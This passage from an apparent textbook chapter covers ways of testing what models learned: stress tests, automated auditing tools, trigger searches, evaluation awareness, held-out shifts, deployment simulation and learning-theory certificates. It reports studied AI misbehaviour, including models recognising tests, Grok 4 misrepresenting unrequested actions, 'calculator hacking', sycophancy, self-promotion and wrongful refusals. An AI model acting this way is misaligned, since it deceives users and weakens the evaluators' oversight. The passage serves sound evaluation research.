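Asking the bird-name model what year it is would be a stress test. A model that is old-fashioned only about birds would give the current year, and a model with a nineteenth-century persona would not. In general, the tester identifies an unintended solution the model may have learned, finds inputs on which it and the intended solution give different answers, and checks which answer the trained model gives.

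Let f be the intended function, g the rival and h the trained model. The inputs on which f and g differ form their disagreement set. Let q be the share of that set on which h differs from f. Then q is 0 if h follows f and 1 if h follows g. If more than two answers are possible, h may match neither, which suggests that the tester has named the wrong rival.

A tester who knows the suspected unintended solution g can directly write an input on which g and the intended solution give different outputs. If such inputs are rare, random sampling may need a vast number of tries to find one.

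### Three types of test

An ordinary test on held-out data supports one claim, that the model will do about as well on average on future data from the same distribution. D'Amour and colleagues call an explicit statement of expected behaviour like this a contract, and they use stress tests to check contracts that ordinary tests don't check. As an example of failure, they cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink doctors had used to mark lesions they thought cancerous. The table applies their three types of stress test to such a network.

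| Type | Expected behaviour | Test for reliance on ink |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stratified | Performance is similar across subgroups of the test data | Compare accuracy on marked and unmarked lesions |
| Shifted | Average performance holds up when the data change in a specific way | Add ink to every photograph and measure accuracy again |
| Contrastive | A particular change to an input leaves the output unchanged | Compare the two diagnoses of each lesion, with and without ink |

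The stratified test needs no new photographs, but its result can be hard to interpret. Doctors mark the lesions that worry them, so marked lesions may be easier or harder to diagnose for reasons unrelated to the ink.

The shifted test avoids this problem because the lesions stay the same, but changes in individual diagnoses can cancel out in the average. Suppose adding ink makes the network diagnose cancer in 30 more lesions. If 15 of these are harmless and 15 are cancers it had previously missed, its accuracy doesn't change. The contrastive test would detect all 30 changes. It also doesn't require knowing the correct diagnoses, only assuming that ink should make no difference.

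### CoinRun and a rival nobody has named

In CoinRun, the rival solution was "run to the right-hand end", and the disagreement set was the levels with the coin somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues ran a shifted test. A contrastive test would build each level twice, moving only the coin, and compare the agent's routes.

A test designed to detect one unintended solution can detect another only by luck. Suppose an agent trained with coins in random places passes the moved-coin test but has learned to touch anything round and yellow. If the coin is the only round, yellow object in the test levels, this rule matches the intended one on all of them, and adding more levels with moved coins would not expose the difference.

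A tester can also misinterpret a failed test if the unintended solution the agent actually learned is not among those the tester suspected. For example, agents that chose a yellow gem over a red line appeared to be following colour, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek cast doubt on that explanation by offering them a green line.

### Letting language models write the tests

Automated auditing is meant to reduce how much the tester has to specify about the unintended solutions they suspect. One language model writes test inputs, the target model responds, and another language model judges the responses.

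*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) starts from a description of a single behaviour, such as sycophancy or self-preservation. A language model expands the description and invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour. The language model then plays the user, and simulates any software the model being tested tries to use, until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts, although the team had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying its mistakes.

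Bloom measures known behaviours and is not meant to discover new ones. Gupta and colleagues tested it on ten models, each with hidden instructions that gave it an odd habit, and found a clear difference from the ordinary model for nine of them. The exception was the model instructed to promote itself. The transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. Nobody had planted that habit in the ordinary model, but Bloom revealed it only because someone had already named self-promotion as a behaviour to look for.

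A low score can also reflect a weak tester. One planted habit was to become increasingly cheerful as a conversation went on. The scores of the altered and ordinary models differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 played the user, and by about 6 points when other models did. Someone who tested only with GPT-5 might well have cleared the altered model.

Petri, the tool that Chen and colleagues used to audit GPT-4.1, is designed to explore more widely. According to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), researchers supply short descriptions of scenarios, and the first release included 111. An auditor model acts out each scenario with the target and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. A judge model scores every transcript on 36 dimensions. Some are general, such as whether the transcript needs attention, so the judge can flag behaviour that the scenario's author did not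 expect.

In some scenarios, the target model was an autonomous agent in a fictional company and found evidence of wrongdoing. Several models tried to report it to outsiders. The researchers then wrote scenarios in which the company's actions were explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, and some models still tried to report them. Anthropic suggests that the models were responding partly to the narrative pattern. The automated search found the original behavior, but people designed the test that distinguished "report serious harm" from "report whatever looks like a cover-up".

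Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes another finding that depended on people. Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users, so the researchers read its transcripts. They noticed that it often took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that Petri relied on people for good hypotheses, because models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that now develops Petri, has since combined the two tools in *Petri Bloom*, which generates Petri's scenarios from a description of a behaviour. A person still has to name the behaviour.

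### Searching for the trigger

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, also name the failure in advance but leave its trigger open. Their search tool, SURF, starts with a description of some behaviour in the wrong place, such as contradicting a user who is right. It also needs a long list of prompt features, such as "the query is in Russian", which the team extracted from the training data of Tülu 3, an open model. The search then repeats three steps:

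1. It draws up to five features for each of about 360 prompts, and a language model writes prompts that have those features.
2. The target answers, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100, where a score above 70 means a clear failure.
3. It keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each feature a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it. Features with more weight are more likely to be drawn in the next round.

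If a feature occurs in kept prompts that scored 90, 80 and 70, its weight is 240. The next round is four times as likely to draw it as a feature that occurs in only one kept prompt, with a score of 60. The team usually ran 15 searches in parallel, because each tended to settle on a different group of features.

Some of the failures were odd. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. GPT-5.1 turned a list of plans for sunny, rainy and snowy days into Python code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers.

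Tülu 3 wrote code that nobody had asked for when a prompt used formal language. Its training data are public, so Murray and colleagues could look for the cause. They used a second tool, which finds training answers similar to the faulty one and counts the features their prompts share. Formal vocabulary was concentrated in the coding data. The word "elucidate", for example, appeared about 2,000 times, 85 per cent of them in a single coding dataset. Few people listing alternatives to the intended rule, "write code when the user wants code", would have thought of "write code when the user says elucidate". SURF is therefore a partial answer to the objection that a tester must already know the unintended solution.

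The failures were fairly robust to rewording. Murray and colleagues reworded the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version, and the average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent. These rates don't measure how often users would write such prompts. In the search for wrongful refusals, all 75 of the prompts they kept for Haiku 4.5 led to a wrongful refusal, compared with about one in 75 for Claude Opus 4.5. Those figures measure how well the search succeeded rather than how often the models fail in ordinary use.

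A search that finds little is harder to interpret. Murray and colleagues found few cases of misplaced mathematics in most models, and they could not tell whether those models handled mathematics better or the search had worked less well. They also tested only single questions and answers, so they would have missed failures that emerge over a long conversation.

Once a search has suggested a trigger, a tester can add it to tasks where it should make no difference and see whether the model's behaviour changes. One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets often paired LaTeX, a typesetting code, with answers that used a Python algebra library. Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other mathematics problems without changing their meaning. Tülu 3's use of the library rose by 50 per cent and its accuracy fell, because it had no access to the library and made up the results. In another test, they rewrote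 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises. Its answers became 70 per cent shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14 per cent, while Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, changed little. This supports their view that Tülu 3's training data caused the drop, since both models would presumably have done worse if the rewriting had made the questions harder.

### Equal scores, different misbehaviour

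Testers often add up the results of a stress test, which can hide a failure that the individual answers would reveal. Researchers commonly measure emergent misalignment by the share of bad answers to eight questions that Betley's team selected in the original study. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) examined how much that share reveals. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and asked all 104 resulting models the eight questions. They also measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, using 3,202 test items. For each model, they left out items from the same field as its training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice, for example, would be expected to give it.

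For each behaviour, let r be the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. They define the shift as

(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

which is the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. A rise from 0.2 to 0.6, for instance, is a shift of 0.5.

The eight-question score predicted the overall amount of change well, with a correlation of 0.84 with the average shift, but was much worse at predicting which behaviours had changed. Among the 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 in their shift on at least one behaviour. The median of the largest difference within each pair was 0.28. It was only 0.07 when the team compared a model with itself on different samples of the test items.

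Two of the datasets, insecure code and misaligned mathematics answers, produced an average score of 0.00 on the eight questions. Insecure code still raised discrimination by a shift of 0.18, and the mathematics answers raised deception by a shift of 0.31. The second shift is smaller than it looks because the models' deception rates were already between 0.46 and 0.70 before fine-tuning. From a starting rate of 0.6, it would be a rise of about 12 percentage points. But a developer who relied on the eight questions would have missed both changes.

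Using 56 questions of the same kind instead of eight reduced the unexplained variation in the behaviour profiles only from 40.5 to 35.8 per cent. Part of the mismatch may arise because the question scores describe the model after fine-tuning, whereas the shifts describe how fine-tuning changed it. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so they can't tell how much the random seed contributes to differences between profiles. That contribution matters for explaining the profiles, but it doesn't make the test adequate, because the test has to assess whichever model the developer is about to release.

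A pass on a fixed test therefore applies only to the behaviours that its questions bring out, and a single combined score may barely reflect some of those. Reporting eight separate scores fixes the problem of combining them, but doesn't help detect a ninth behaviour that the test leaves out.

### When the model recognises the test

The inputs may also reveal that they belong to a test, which is the problem Santos-Grueiro's theorem describes. The ability to distinguish tests from real use is called evaluation awareness.

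Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could recognize tests, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model whether a transcript came from a test, using up to five questions chosen to suit that model. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 would be guessing, and the newest model did best within each of the three families of closed models. The models may have been responding partly to writing style. In a separate experiment, all six models tested judged conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, so the team corrected the main scores for who had written the transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using six models' internal activations.

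A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, or may not act on its conclusion. The evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are being tested has little effect on how reasoning models behave. But Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested also changed its safety-relevant behaviour. Both findings could be right, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. One outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

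Developers can make tests more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote scenarios and added a filter that rejects implausible moves by the auditor. On Claude models, these changes reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3 per cent. Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models. This suggests that models had not been behaving much better in the tests where they stated such awareness, though nobody measured how far unstated awareness fell. Anthropic has since added an option to test a model with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use.

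In the more realistic scenarios, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Judging from the transcripts, the added realism made the opportunity to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed it. A tester therefore needs to confirm that the model noticed the opportunity before counting the result as a pass.

When models can recognise a test, a pass usually loses more of its value as evidence than a fail does. Suppose 20 per cent of models are inadequate, and a test fails 90 per cent of the inadequate ones and 5 per cent of the adequate ones. The chance that a model is inadequate is then 2.6 per cent if it passes and 82 per cent if it fails. Now suppose half of the inadequate models that would have failed recognise the test and therefore behave well. The chance of inadequacy rises from 2.6 to 12.6 per cent after a pass, and falls from 82 to 69 per cent after a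 fail.

A fail can also mislead. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. If this doubled the share of adequate models that fail, the chance that a failing model is inadequate would drop further, to 53 per cent. But a fail, unlike a pass, gives the tester something to investigate. They can examine the transcript and repeat the scenario under more realistic conditions.

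### What a fail and a pass establish

Failing a stress test proves that the model departed from the intended solution on the test's inputs and under its conditions. It doesn't prove that the model follows the suspected unintended solution, because some other rule may give the same answers on those inputs. It also doesn't prove that the model is inadequate, because that depends on how common such inputs are in deployment.

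Suppose f and g differ on a share w of deployment inputs, and the test inputs are a random sample of those. If the model gets a share q of the test inputs wrong, its errors where f and g differ add w·q to its overall error rate. With q at 40 per cent and w at 0.5 per cent, they add 0.2 percentage points. That alone exceeds a tolerance of 0.1 per cent, but the model could still be adequate if the tolerance is 1 per cent.

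A pass can give strong assurance about the same small set of inputs. If the model makes no errors on 299 random inputs from the disagreement set, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that q is below 1 per cent. With w at 0.5 per cent, errors on that set then affect at most 0.005 per cent of deployment inputs. Establishing the same limit by sampling from all deployment inputs would take about 60,000 of them, although that sample would also cover every other kind of error. The stress test provides no direct evidence about whether the model matches f and g on the other 99.5 per cent of inputs, where the two agree.

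No such calculation is possible for the automated searches, because the prompts they generate are not a random sample of what users would write. Planted faults are a better guide to how much confidence a clean result justifies, and Bloom's results on its ten planted habits provide some initial evidence. But Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom a description of each habit beforehand, so a developer can't use those results to estimate how often it would miss a habit that nobody had described.

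## Evaluation on held-out distribution shifts

In a held-out shift evaluation, the developer sets aside a whole source of data, such as one hospital, one country or one year, trains the model on the rest, and tests it on the part set aside. If the model has learned an unintended solution that works only in the training sources, its accuracy should drop on the held-out source. The developer doesn't need to suspect that failure beforehand, as they would for a stress test.

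Benchmarks of this kind exist for several practical tasks. One trains models to recognise animals in photographs from some camera traps and tests them on photographs from traps in other places, where the angle, lighting and background differ. Another trains models on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tests them on images from 2016 to 2018. It scores each model by its performance in the region of the world where it does worst.

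Testing on a held-out source directly measures how the model does on that source, but the developer usually cares more about sources from which nobody has data. The result is evidence about those only if they differ from the training sources in much the same way as the held-out one does. The test can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on the held-out source. Suppose the designers of CoinRun had sorted their training levels by background scenery and held out one kind of scenery. The coin would still have been at the right-hand end of every held-out level, so agents that ignored the coin would have passed.

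Developers often repeat the procedure with each source held out in turn. Each repetition trains a separate model, so the results are mainly evidence about the specification and the learner. The final model is trained on all the sources, so there is no held-out source left to test it on.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied this procedure to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a model break its safety rules or instructions to an AI agent hidden in an email. Fomin used 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, merged into 17. A simple classifier scored each prompt using the activations of Llama-3.1-8B.

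The AUROC was 0.997 on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. The chance that a random harmless prompt scores higher than a random malicious one therefore rose from 3 in 1,000 to 88 in 1,000. The 0.997 comes from the six datasets with official test sets, but cross-validation over all the data gave 0.996. Across four language models, the AUROC was 0.080 to 0.165 lower on held-out datasets than in cross-validation.

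Part of the drop might come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers, which may use different scales. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets, from 94.5 to 69.1 per cent on one and only from 97.9 to 96.7 per cent on another.

Eleven of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier that recognised the dataset could predict the label from that alone. A second classifier identified the dataset from the same activations with 89.1 per cent accuracy. Dataset recognition can't be the whole explanation, though, because there was also a gap of 12.5 points on datasets that mixed the two kinds of prompt. Deleting 14 features that Fomin had identified as shortcuts barely changed the result.

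The held-out results also depended on the learner. When a dataset of attacks on AI agents was held out of training, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9 per cent of the attacks in that dataset, and the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Both had learned from the same remaining datasets and had looked nearly perfect in cross-validation.

Fomin warns that the method will understate the drop in deployment if the datasets were all built in similar ways. If the datasets are unlike real traffic, the method can overstate or understate the drop.

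### Accuracy on the line

Held-out results would be more useful if performance on a new source followed a rule. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found good evidence that it often does. They trained more than 3,000 models of many types and compared each model's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on shifted data. They plotted both accuracies on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. On this scale, 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes 1.28.

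For many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.7 per cent of the variation among 1,060 models on a new set of photographs collected in the same way as a standard one, and 98.4 per cent among 162 models on the satellite images. Changing the network's size, the length of training or the amount of data moved a model along the line but not off it.

The tumour images discussed earlier were an exception. Models with 95 per cent accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent (chance) to 95 per cent at a new one. In the camera-trap photographs, models trained from scratch followed a different line from pretrained models and fit it much less closely (R² = 0.536, against 0.881). Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can reverse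 the relationship, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data.

Even a line that fits perfectly describes how models behave under only one shift, and fitting it requires labeled data from that shift. A developer who has tested older models at a second hospital can use the line to predict how a new model will do there, but the line contains no information about a third hospital.

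### The same line for unsafe advice

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a similar pattern in the way misbehaviour spreads between subjects. They fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers in one field, such as medicine, that were either unsafe or excessively sycophantic. They then measured how often each model behaved the same way in that field and in others, such as cooking or do-it-yourself. Let p_ID be the rate of the behaviour in the training field and p_OOD the rate in another field. They fitted

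Φ⁻¹(p_OOD) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_ID).

In an invented example, α = −0.3 and β = 0.8. If a model gives unsafe answers to 50 per cent of medical questions, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, so the right-hand side is −0.3 and the forecast for the other field is about 38 per cent. If it gives unsafe answers to 90 per cent of medical questions, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.3, or about 0.73, and the forecast is about 77 per cent.

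In the 14 main pairs of fields, a single line fitted to all five models had an R² of at least 0.9. But a developer with a new model needs to know how well such a line predicts models left out of the fit. For those, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice, so in half the unsafe advice cases about a third or more of the variation was unexplained.

The results for OLMo-3-7B show how such a prediction can fail. When the models learned from unsafe advice on extreme sports, the slope for medical questions was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four models. With the intercept from the example, a model at 90 per cent in the training field would reach 71 per cent in the other field on a slope of 0.66, but 46 per cent on a slope of 0.16.

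The training procedure can change the line too. Changing the learning rate or weight decay mostly moved models along it, as in the image experiments, but updating only three consecutive layers could change its slope. For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 when the team updated the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated the last three. Anyone who fits the line for one procedure and uses it for the other would mispredict the spread. For sycophancy, the choice between early and late layers made little difference.

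Because of these results, we can use held-out fields to check for emergent misalignment, but only fields that somebody has already tested. Checking the bird-name model this way would have required an earlier result linking training on bird names to answers about the number of US states.

### Whether one shift predicts another

The evidence so far concerns new models under a familiar shift. But before deployment, developers usually have one model and face a shift that nobody has sampled. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, studied whether success under one shift predicts success under another.

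They used eight datasets for a language task in which the model judges how two sentences are related, for example whether the first implies the second. They fine-tuned seven models on up to 128 examples from one of two of these datasets, and at regular points during training tested each model on all the others. Scores on any two held-out datasets tend to rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove that effect, the team computed partial correlations:

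1. For each held-out dataset d, they fitted a curve f_d that predicts the model's score on d from its score s on data like its training data.
2. At each checkpoint they took the residual e_d = s_d − f_d(s), where s_d is the actual score on d. It measures how much better the model did than expected.
3. They correlated the residuals of each pair of held-out datasets.

Suppose a model's ordinary accuracy predicts a score of 70 per cent on both A and B, and the model scores 76 on A. A positive partial correlation between the two scores would be a reason to expect more than 70 on B. If the correlation were near zero, the result on A would not change the prediction for B.

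Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern in the correlations between datasets. The same two datasets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and neither larger models nor a different training dataset made the results more consistent.

Which model looks safer to deploy can depend on which dataset the developer holds out. After training on one of the datasets, OPT-30B, an older open model from Meta, scored 86.0 per cent on a second dataset and 49.7 per cent on a third, where guessing gives 50. OLMo2-32B scored 84.1 and 69.6 per cent on the same two. On a fourth dataset, OPT-30B scored 76.8 per cent and OLMo2-32B scored 60.7.

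The study covers one task and models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the team could not establish whether the models had seen the test data in pretraining. Its result is compatible with the straight lines, because those describe how a model's general skill carries over to a given shift, and Boglioni and colleagues removed the effect of general skill. But models that a developer is considering for release will mostly have similar, high scores on ordinary tests, so they will differ mainly in how they handle shifts in ways that general skill does not explain. There is little evidence that these differences carry over from one shift to the next.

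A developer with several held-out sources should therefore look at the worst result as well as the average. If a model does well on six sources and fails on the seventh, the average hides the most useful finding, that the model fails on some plausible sources.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Sometimes the developer has inputs from the new setting but no correct answers for them. The earlier proof showed that no method can estimate accuracy from such inputs under every kind of shift, but a method might work for the shifts that occur in practice.

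A method that Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022 uses a model's confidence to estimate its accuracy on new inputs. The tester takes labelled data from the training distribution and sets a confidence threshold so that the share of inputs below it equals the model's error rate. If the model is wrong on 10 per cent of these inputs, 10 per cent of them should fall below the threshold. The tester then applies the same threshold to the new inputs. If 25 per cent fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 75 per cent.

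For one standard image network, the estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on newly collected versions of its test photographs. The errors rose to between 6.6 and 18.3 points when the new pictures showed unfamiliar kinds of a familiar category.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes another method, which uses the rate at which pairs of models agree. When models' accuracy on shifted data is linearly related to their accuracy on the original data, their agreement rates tend to follow a similar line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a tester can fit the agreement line and use it to estimate accuracy on the shifted data.

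*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it computed the rank correlation between a method's scores for the models and the models' true accuracy, and counted the method as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7. The table gives some of the results.

| Shift | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods (of ten) |
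| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificially corrupted photographs | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| New photographs, collected like the old | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Wildlife at new camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tumours at a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Hair colour, tested on blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of one patient group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

With a negative correlation, someone who chose a model by its score would tend to choose a worse one. Even a correlation of 1 would guarantee only the order of the models, but a developer who can tolerate at most 1 per cent error needs to know the error rate itself.

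The methods did worst on datasets with a strong misleading correlation. In the training data for the hair-colour task, most blond people were women and most men had dark hair. The models learned to use sex as a cue, and they confidently classified blond men as not blond. A method that estimates accuracy from confidence therefore overestimates the model's performance. Yu and colleagues also tested five methods on subgroups of another dataset that had no such correlation, and these methods worked reasonably well on average.

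Methods that estimate accuracy without labels can detect that a picture is blurred or hard, but they are least reliable when the model has learned an unintended solution and applies it with confidence. This is a serious weakness for our purposes. A colour-first model would probably be just as confident about a blue square as about a blue circle, so a confidence threshold would produce a high accuracy estimate even if the person had meant shape.

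### Simulating the deployment

Companies that run chatbots can get much closer to the real deployment distribution, because they have records of what people typed into the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI used such records to test new models:

1. Sample conversations from the previous model's deployment, with identifying information removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
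2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is yet tracking.
4. Count each known kind with a language model that follows fixed grading instructions. Its rate in the simulation is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release.

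The simulation was best at predicting the direction of large changes. It was correct in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's older test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, was correct in 7 of the 13.

The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, and across 60 forecasts their correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, so even a forecast of no change would get much of the pattern right. Williams and colleagues found that the simulation had no overall advantage over assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It was better for eight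 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and a developer mainly needs forecasts for changes of that size.

The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the source of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the simulator. Because the conversations were GPT-5.4's own, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulator. The simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the change in conversations between releases mattered less than the team had expected. They suspect the simulator's errors came mainly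 from a mismatch in how they generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

Tools such as web browsers and code editors are harder to simulate because their responses depend on the state of the outside world. In a separate experiment on coding by OpenAI employees, a language model simulated the tools' responses. A second model, asked to pick out the real session, chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time when the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, and records of past tool use, and 11.6 per cent of the time without them.

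Real prompts also make models less likely to recognise a test. When asked to classify conversations as tests or real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9 per cent of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones.

Deployment simulation also weakens the objection, because nobody has to guess which inputs will expose an unintended solution. When the team ran the search on older data, it found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared, so OpenAI could have learned of it before releasing that model. This is a single case of a fairly common behaviour, and the search still depends on recognising a reply as misbehaviour.

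The method assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. A model with new abilities may attract new uses that are missing from the records. The data also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and software that calls the model directly, so the forecasts do not cover them.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. In 63.9 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An outside auditor could use these forecasts to spot a large problem, but could hardly use them to certify a low rate.

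### No failures in 10,000 tests

Even if the tests resemble real use and the model passes every one, its failure rate could still be above zero. As with the 299 random inputs earlier, passing n independent tests gives 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 tests, that limit is about 0.03 per cent, which would mean about 3,000 failures over 10 million uses.

This is more than enough for a film recommender but far too weak for a system that could cause a catastrophe with one action, and adding data strengthens it only slowly. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million (the chance is about one in ten).

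They also calculated that a new kind of misbehaviour would have to occur in about 0.003 per cent of conversations, or nearly 300 in 10 million, for their search of about 700,000 real conversations to find it. This assumes that the search finds every kind that occurs at least ten times, and allows for up to ten new kinds. If the search can miss a kind that occurs ten times, the true threshold is higher.

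Independence matters most when the tests come from only a few sources. Suppose a diagnostic model makes no errors on 1,000 scans from each of ten new hospitals. For those hospitals, the 10,000 scans support the bound of 0.03 per cent. But if a hospital's scanner or staining method determines whether the model works there, the developer has tested only ten independent cases. Even if the ten hospitals are a random sample, the developer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the model would fail at no more than 26 per cent of all hospitals. More scans from the same ten hospitals would not lower that figure, but passing at another 290 hospitals would lower it to 1 per cent.

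## Certificates that hold under stated assumptions

Most of the tests so far require somebody to judge the model's answers, and greater assurance requires judging more of them. In another approach, from learning theory, the developer assumes something about the intended rule and then proves a limit on the deployment error using only unlabelled inputs. Garg and colleagues' theorem implies that nobody can do this for every classifier without assumptions, so a certificate is only as reliable as its assumptions.

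### A gap between two doses

Suppose a trial tested a drug at doses between 0 and 1. No patient on 0.4 or less improved, every patient on 0.6 or more improved, and nobody received a dose in between. Half the patients improved. A learner has to predict from the dose whether a patient will improve, and we assume that patients improve only at or above some threshold dose, and always do so there. Every threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 fits the data, so the learner has to pick one, say 0.5.

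The model can be wrong only about doses between its threshold and the true one, and both thresholds lie in the gap. Its deployment error is therefore at most the share of deployment doses in the gap. Suppose a hospital supplies 1,000 recent prescriptions, without outcomes, and 12 of them are in the gap. The model is wrong about at most 12 of the 1,000, and with 95 per cent confidence its error rate on future prescriptions of the same kind is at most 1.9 per cent. If the hospital had supplied 299 prescriptions and none had been in the gap, the limit would have been 1 per cent. Random testing also needed 299 inputs to reach that limit, but it required the right answer for each one.

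The check does not require knowing the true threshold or which wrong threshold the learner would pick. This is a counterexample to the premise that a tester must know the unintended solution to find inputs that expose it. At a tolerance of 2 per cent, the trial data are adequate for any learner that returns a threshold fitting them, whatever its inductive bias. A failed check is less informative, because with 30 per cent of prescriptions in the gap, the error could be anywhere from zero, if the learner picks the right threshold, to 30 per cent.

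Now suppose that doses above 1 are toxic and that patients who take them don't improve. The hospital prescribes such doses to 30 per cent of its patients and never prescribes a dose in the gap. Every threshold in the gap gives the same predictions for the hospital's patients, including that the overdosed ones will improve, so the check certifies an error of zero when the true error is 30 per cent. The check compares thresholds only with one another, so it cannot reveal that the true rule is now an interval.

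### Accept or reject

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a general form of this check. The learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution, unlabelled inputs from deployment, and a class of rules that is supposed to contain the true one. It either rejects or accepts, and if it accepts it returns a classifier. Two conditions must each hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

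- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of deployment inputs.
- **Completeness:** if the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

Soundness alone would allow a learner that rejects everything, but completeness rules it out. Neither condition requires the learner to accept a harmless shift in the inputs, so a rejection is good evidence that the inputs have changed but not that the model would fail on them.

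The gap between 0.4 and 0.6 is an example of a disagreement region, the set of inputs on which two rules from the class give different answers even though both are nearly always right on the training distribution. Klivans and colleagues prove that if this region is rare enough in training, a learner can satisfy both conditions by fitting the training data, counting the deployment inputs that fall in the region, and rejecting if there are too many.

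### The quantity nobody can measure

Often no rule in the class is perfect on both distributions. The standard measure of how far the class falls short is

λ = min over f in the class of [ training error of f + deployment error of f ],

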